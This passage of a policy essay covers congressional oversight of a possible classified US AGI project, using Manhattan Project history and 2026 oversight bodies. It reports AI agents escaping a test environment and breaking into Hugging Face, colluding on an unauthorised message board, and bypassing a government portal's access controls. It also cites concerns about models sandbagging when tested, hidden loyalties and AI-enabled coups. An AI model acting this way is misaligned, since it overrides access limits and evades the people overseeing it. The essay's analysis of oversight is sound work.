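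Others doubt that the United States needs a project, since private companies are already building advanced AI with investors' money. Critics of the US-China commission said it had offered very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Harris and Harris pointed to a trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI infrastructure, but China might spend that money for ordinary commercial reasons.

A full takeover may also be unlikely. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, expected the government to gradually tighten its control over AI companies. Events so far fit that forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to work without its usual limits, but it did not take over the company. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed.

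### What exists in December 2026

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and is supposed to combine national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform, according to BNO News' *Trump signs order creating national “Genesis Mission” for AI research* (2025). The mission's stated purpose is to use AI to speed up science in fields such as energy and biotechnology, but the order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, accepted the comparison without question. Some of the work may well be classified, because the department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

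On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have internal teams and outside auditors check that the controls work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum controls in place.

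On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to finish its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

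Clayton's three vice chairs each run a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who negotiated with Anthropic over its limits on military use, is developing ways for companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. The other committees cover critical infrastructure and law enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but that the task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

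The task force's report will go to Trump and should cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort had no lasting basis in law. The Justice Department's own AI task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions and deals with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

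None of these bodies is a classified AGI project. Clayton's task force coordinates policy, and its published remit does not include training a model. It puts the head of the intelligence community in charge of AI policy, which might make a later secret project easier to organise, though this is speculation.

The lack of public evidence for a secret government AGI project is only moderately reassuring. A project that trained its own leading models would need huge data centres and hundreds of scarce researchers, and someone would probably notice. But the Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. A small team adapting a company's existing model on a classified network would leave far fewer signs than a project that trained its own.

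### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Its first money came from a presidential emergency fund and from the wartime science office. After the Army took over in 1942, it paid for the work from broad accounts such as "Expediting Production", so the budget documents revealed nothing about a bomb.

By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed new money, and officials decided they had to tell a few legislators why. On 18 February War Secretary Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime science office, met the three most senior House leaders, Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June officials briefed four senators. The seven legislators helped get the money through without a debate, and their colleagues voted for it without knowing what it was for.

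Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was less cooperative. Early in 1945 he pressed for an explanation of the spending, but officials persuaded him not to raise the matter publicly. That May he and four other committee members toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Manhattan Project officials briefed seven legislators, close to the number in today's Gang of Eight, but no law required the officials to tell anyone. They briefed the legislators because they needed money, about a year after construction had begun at the main plants. Congress never examined whether the project was worth its cost or how the president might use the bomb.

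The officials had a strong case for secrecy, since the country was at war and they feared that Germany was building a bomb too. But the secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949.

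Aschenbrenner wrote that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and that the country should not repeat this with AGI. His advice is sensible, but the history is slightly wrong. Some legislators were briefed, and Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, belonged to the small group that advised President Roosevelt on the bomb. Wallace's successor, Harry Truman, was not briefed until he became president.

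### How Stimson turned Truman away

As a senator, Truman led a committee that looked for waste and corruption in war contracts. In June 1943 his investigators asked about a large land purchase near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford plutonium plant. Stimson told Truman by telephone that it was part of a very important secret development. Truman replied that Stimson would not "have to say another word" and called off the inquiry.

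Truman soon learned more, and in July he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a federal judge and former senator, that the plant would make "a terrific explosion" for a secret weapon. The letter partly supports Stimson's fear that legislators would talk.

Complaints about waste at Hanford continued, and in March 1944 Truman asked Stimson to let someone from the committee inspect the site. Stimson refused, and in his diary called Truman "a nuisance and a pretty untrustworthy man." He did not get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president and less than four months before Hiroshima.

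Truman's committee had subpoena power and a good reputation, but he gave up his first inquiry after one telephone call. He had no way to tell a necessary secret from a wasteful one, and during a war he was probably right to give Stimson the benefit of the doubt. A better arrangement would have let at least one cleared investigator examine the contracts without learning how the bomb worked.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

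After the war, Congress refused to leave nuclear work to the Army. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave that work to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the legal category of restricted data. The act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission.

The commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress used again for the intelligence committees in 1980. The joint committee could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do, so nuclear legislation did not have to pass through rival committees. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the joint committee informed about atomic matters, and required every other agency to provide any nuclear information the committee requested. From 1963 the commission's entire budget depended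 on annual authorisation bills that the joint committee wrote. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged the joint committee probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used much of its power to promote nuclear technology. In 1949 its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, which the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed. The committee championed nuclear submarines and power stations, and in 1957 it backed a law limiting how much companies would have to pay after a reactor accident.

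Members had good political reasons for this enthusiasm. Clinton Anderson represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson represented Washington, home of Hanford. Unlike intelligence oversight, atomic energy brought jobs to members' constituents. Members therefore worked hard and became experts, but many also wanted the industry to grow.

The committee also exposed the commission to criticism. In 1957 it held public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which gave scientists a prominent platform to dispute official reassurances. But by the early 1970s critics complained that both bodies were neglecting reactor safety in order to promote nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

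The House stripped the joint committee of its power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year. Several ordinary committees took over parts of its work. This made it harder for one group of enthusiasts to control nuclear policy, but no single committee could now follow a nuclear program from research to finished weapon.

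## How an AGI project would differ from an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency mostly collects information, while an AGI project would build a product. It would need huge data centres, and it would start with methods and staff from private companies. If the government classified such a project, the rules on secrecy and congressional briefings would apply to it much as they do to the CIA. But overseers would find some things easier to check than they are at the CIA, and others much harder.

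### What outsiders could see

Training a leading AI model takes buildings full of specialised chips, and the largest sites use about as much electricity as a big nuclear reactor produces. Utilities, neighbours and satellite companies can notice such a site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes using electricity grid data to track China's AI data centres, and remote sensing to find undeclared ones. American reporters could look for a secret American project in much the same way.

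But a visible building reveals little about the work inside. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from forbidden ones. The NSA held a public groundbreaking for its data centre in Utah in January 2011, more than two years before Edward Snowden revealed what the agency was collecting. A secret project could also rent part of a commercial data centre, where its power use would not stand out.

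Outside experts already understand much of the technology, because companies and universities developed it. They could tell a senator whether an official's claim about an AI model was plausible, which hardly anyone outside the NSA could do for its telephone program. They might also notice if well-known colleagues disappeared from public view to work for the government. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

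But outsiders' knowledge would soon go out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the delay to grow as they approach AGI.

### Records of everything

An AGI project could automatically record every instruction its AI systems received and every command they ran. If the logs went straight to an inspector general's own computers, they would be much harder to destroy than MKUltra's files were.

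Such records have already helped investigators, giving them detail they seldom get when investigating a human conspiracy. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised.

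Someone would still have to read the logs, and the project's managers would decide which ones to keep and who could see them. A model's written account of its reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to why it acted.

### Companies, investors and allies

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who advised the Biden White House on national security, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that allies, state and local governments, and technology companies can help check secret uses of AI. The federal government needs their information, infrastructure or cooperation, so they have some bargaining power. For example, a state regulator could ask who will use a new power line, and an ally could refuse to share intelligence until it knew how an AI system would use that intelligence.

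Investors would also want to know whether the government planned to take over a company they owned. But none of these groups has a duty to inform citizens. Telephone companies kept quiet for years about the NSA's collection of call records, and Anthropic could not see how officials used Claude on classified networks.

### Fewer people who could object

Snowden, the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm and the AT&T technician Mark Klein each exposed part of a secret program that needed many employees. An AGI project might need far fewer if AI systems did most of the research.

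Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both measures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the second. People also remain heavily involved at OpenAI, where they had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, Help Net Security reported in September.

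If the trend continues, Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the most advanced systems are safe. A small group is much less likely to be exposed than a large one, according to Grimes's rough model of how secrets fail. A manager who wanted something illegal done would also have fewer employees to persuade.

Kokotajlo thinks a company's leaders would have good reason to tell the president about a secret AGI project. An employee who later complained could then expect little help from the White House, because the president would already support the project and might see the complaint as treason.

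AI systems might raise objections themselves. Kokotajlo lists as an open question whether they should ever defy their instructions and report wrongdoing. But the people running the project would decide how to train them, so overseers could not count on them to object.

### Months instead of years

Even the quickest major exposure took about four years, and several successive AI models could become obsolete in that time. Anthropic says the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, while the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months to reach Congress. A yearly approval, like the one the surveillance court gives for Section 702, might cover several generations of models.

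In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations. He concludes that much would depend on the judgment and values of whoever held the key posts. If he is right, overseers would need to be present when those people made decisions, because a report six months later would describe a system the project had already replaced.

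### Deeks's double black box

Deeks calls an agency's use of AI in secret national security decisions a "double black box". Classification hides the decisions from most of the people who might question them. The officials who made the decisions may not fully understand them, because even an AI system's programmers often can't explain why it produced a particular answer.

Deeks expects AI to make familiar oversight questions harder to answer. A lawyer would have to work out whether an AI tool complies with the law, and an inspector general might struggle to decide who is responsible for an algorithm's error. Congress already has few staff and limited expertise for this work, and courts mostly defer to the executive. In a March 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks described oversight by Congress and the courts as reactive. A reviewer for Lawfare thought her book amply supported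 its central argument.

Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI, but her argument probably applies even more strongly to a project that builds it. In 2009 the NSA admitted that nobody there fully understood its telephone records system, which was ordinary software that people had designed. An AI model is probably harder to understand, because its abilities emerge during training and can surprise its developers.

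Hastings-Woodhouse adds a problem that overseers of ordinary surveillance software don't face. Evidence suggests that models can recognise when they are being tested, and a model that did so might deliberately perform badly or hide its aims. An overseer could then get a false picture even if every official was honest. General expertise in AI may not be enough to prevent this, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

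### Using the system against its overseers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Coups usually require the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove much of that protection.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone inside an AI project could train a model with a hidden loyalty, which it could pass on when it helped build its successors. Or a few leaders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Nobody has tried any of this with AI, and the argument depends on abilities that current systems may lack.

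Less dramatic abuses have precedents. CIA employees searched Senate investigators' files in 2014, and the FBI collected political information on legislators for decades. Both agencies needed staff to search and read the material, which AI systems could do much faster. Kokotajlo predicts that a company's security team would want AI to identify employees who might be leaking. The same tool could also be used to identify a senator's source.

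### Mistakes nobody could undo

Oversight of intelligence agencies has mostly corrected mistakes afterwards. Congress ended bulk telephone collection after 14 years, and several victims of secret experiments received compensation decades later. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that losing control of AI systems more capable than people would be irreversible, and probably catastrophic. The government couldn't take back a model's weights once a thief had copied them.

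Researchers disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. Intelligence agencies have made irreversible mistakes too, some fatal. But if there is even a modest chance that one decision could harm everyone, telling the public afterwards is a much weaker safeguard than it was for COINTELPRO. The most important overseers would be those who could stop the decision beforehand.

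### Private laboratories keep secrets too

The industry that a classified project would replace is not fully open. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up Australian spending on medicines in an internal test. When a government portal for Medicare statistics denied it information, the agent got around the restrictions and viewed unpublished totals and internal file names. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal held no individuals' private or financial data.

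| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has logged the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government | 83 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Most of these dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). KBIA's earlier report, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), put the breach on 18 July. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of runs of its systems, so its records were good enough to reveal it, but nobody had noticed it at the time. The company said it had spent the weeks before notifying Australia "validating and investigating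 the facts". It then wrote to a general government mailbox.

Australia shares some of the blame, because its security agencies had not detected the breach and the email took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese said the inquiry would examine that failure too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Shortly before he made the breach public, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation.

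The public still learned of the breach within about three months, much sooner than it has learned of most secret government programs. Albanese could discuss it freely, and his government could consider criminal charges against the company. If a classified American project had done the same thing, officials could have kept the incident secret and asked Australia to do so too.

### Six designs and four tests

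Several proposals are meant to make AGI development more accountable, though not all of them are designed for a government-run project. The table shows how each design would do on the four tests of accountability if it worked as its supporters intend.

| Design | Know | Understand | Stop | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board and other safety features | Yes, but mainly inside the executive branch | Yes | Yes | Only through edited audit reports |
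| Openness about abilities and risks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Several projects | Partly | Partly | Harder than with one | Partly |
| Open investment | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | No | Only with permission |
| Cleared technical staff for Congress | If agencies share records | Yes | Through the budget | Rarely |

### A board that can halt the work

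Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether the government should centralise AGI development, but she proposes seven safety features in case it does:

1. Technical staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can formally dissent.
2. Staff and leaders can pause training in an emergency.
3. An expert board approves the riskiest decisions.
4. Separate teams audit safety work and estimate the risks.
5. Another office tracks rival countries and plans for crises.
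6. A research program develops ways to verify international agreements.
7. The board limits how far AI systems may speed up the research.

Congress would create the board by law. At set points, such as before a large training run or before a new model is used inside the project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, but extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people.

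These features address several known failures. The board could stop a program, which an inspector general can't do. Dissenting employees could remain anonymous by having someone else present their case to a panel. The limit on speed is meant to keep human review possible. If AI made research 30 times faster, she notes, reviewers might need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up.

The plan has gaps, however. Warnings would go to the board, selected executive officials and internal teams, but not directly to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse also mostly leaves concentration of power out of her paper, although she wants the project to prepare for an attempted coup from within. And she accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Following her rules would therefore probably delay AGI, which would give a president worried about China a reason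 to waive them.

A president could also disable the board by firing its members, as happened to the privacy board. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision increases this risk, because a board that can halt a government project exercises more executive power than one that only gives advice. Congress could limit the damage by banning spending on any large training run the board had not approved. A president who emptied the board would then also stop the project, unless he ignored the ban or persuaded a court to strike it down.

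### Kokotajlo's case for openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up a dangerous race to build AGI. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race almost as hard whatever they know. He also believes China would probably learn about a secret American project, as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project.

He wants companies to publish their best internal test results once their models pass a set level. They would also publish a safety case, let employees criticise it publicly, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the companies' internal models. The weights would stay secret. He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models and safety cases.

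Kokotajlo concedes that openness would help some bad actors learn things sooner. His argument that spies would find out anyway is stronger for China than for terrorists or small states. His plan also gives outsiders no power to stop anything, though public alarm might push Congress to act.

Officials could end this arrangement almost immediately by classifying test results and safety cases. A law requiring publication would help, but the administration has already missed a legal deadline to publish the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion. Kokotajlo's plan is therefore mainly an argument against classifying AGI development. Only some of it, such as letting cleared outside researchers study the models, could be done in a classified project.

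### Several projects instead of one

If several organisations were building AGI, their staff could challenge one another's claims, and the government and Congress would have other experts to consult. Rival systems would also partly address the worry about coups.

The main drawback of competition between companies is that pausing becomes harder. A company that stops to fix a safety problem may lose its lead to a less careful one. Hastings-Woodhouse considers uniform pause rules a key advantage of a single project, since everyone in it would follow them. Bostrom takes no side because he thinks the better choice depends on whether AGI is more like an ordinary technology or an extraordinary danger.

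The government could end this arrangement by merging the projects, or weaken it by making every company accept the same terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that separate companies are a useful check only if at least some of them can withstand the consequences of refusing the government's terms.

### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with shares open to investors around the world. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The company and the government would each have considerable power to block the other, which he calls a kind of "dual veto". Because ordinary regulation may be too slow, he suggests that officials could also work inside the company.

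He argues that this would be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. On a common scale of inequality, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. But these figures compare financial stakes and influence across the world, not accountability to Americans. A shareholder's influence depends on wealth, while each citizen has one vote in an election.

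The disclosure rules for public companies may be the most useful part for oversight. Bostrom lists disclosure, scrutiny and whistleblower provisions among the reasons AI companies have stayed private. He also mentions listing shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to avoid some of those rules, which would remove much of their benefit to the public.

The government could disable the model by seizing the company or forcing foreign owners to sell. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres abroad and even remote switches that a group of countries could jointly use to shut down American sites. Congress would be unlikely to accept those switches for a system it considered vital to defence, and they would give hackers a new target.

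### Evaluators inside the project

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with good access could test models before release and read internal records instead of relying on briefings. The Church Committee wanted similar access for intelligence overseers.

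These promises are voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. A classified project would have more control over its evaluators, because officials could end their access by withdrawing their security clearances, and courts rarely review such decisions. Evaluators would be more independent if Congress chose and paid them and the law let them report directly to the intelligence committees.

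### Technical staff for Congress

Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence whose permanent staff would serve as an in-house think tank. She also proposes a law, modelled on the covert action statute, on high-risk national security AI. If Congress can't agree on that law, she says, it should at least require regular reports on how the government uses such AI.

In 2003 a cleared engineer could have told Senator Rockefeller what to ask about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In overseeing an AGI project, cleared engineers could help members of Congress most if they could run their own tests on the project's models.

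Congress has cut this kind of expertise before, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. It had created the office in 1972 to advise members on science. A new committee might also end up promoting the technology it was meant to oversee, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The executive branch could still shut the engineers out by limiting briefings to the Gang of Eight, so a law creating the staff would need to guarantee that at least one engineer could attend.
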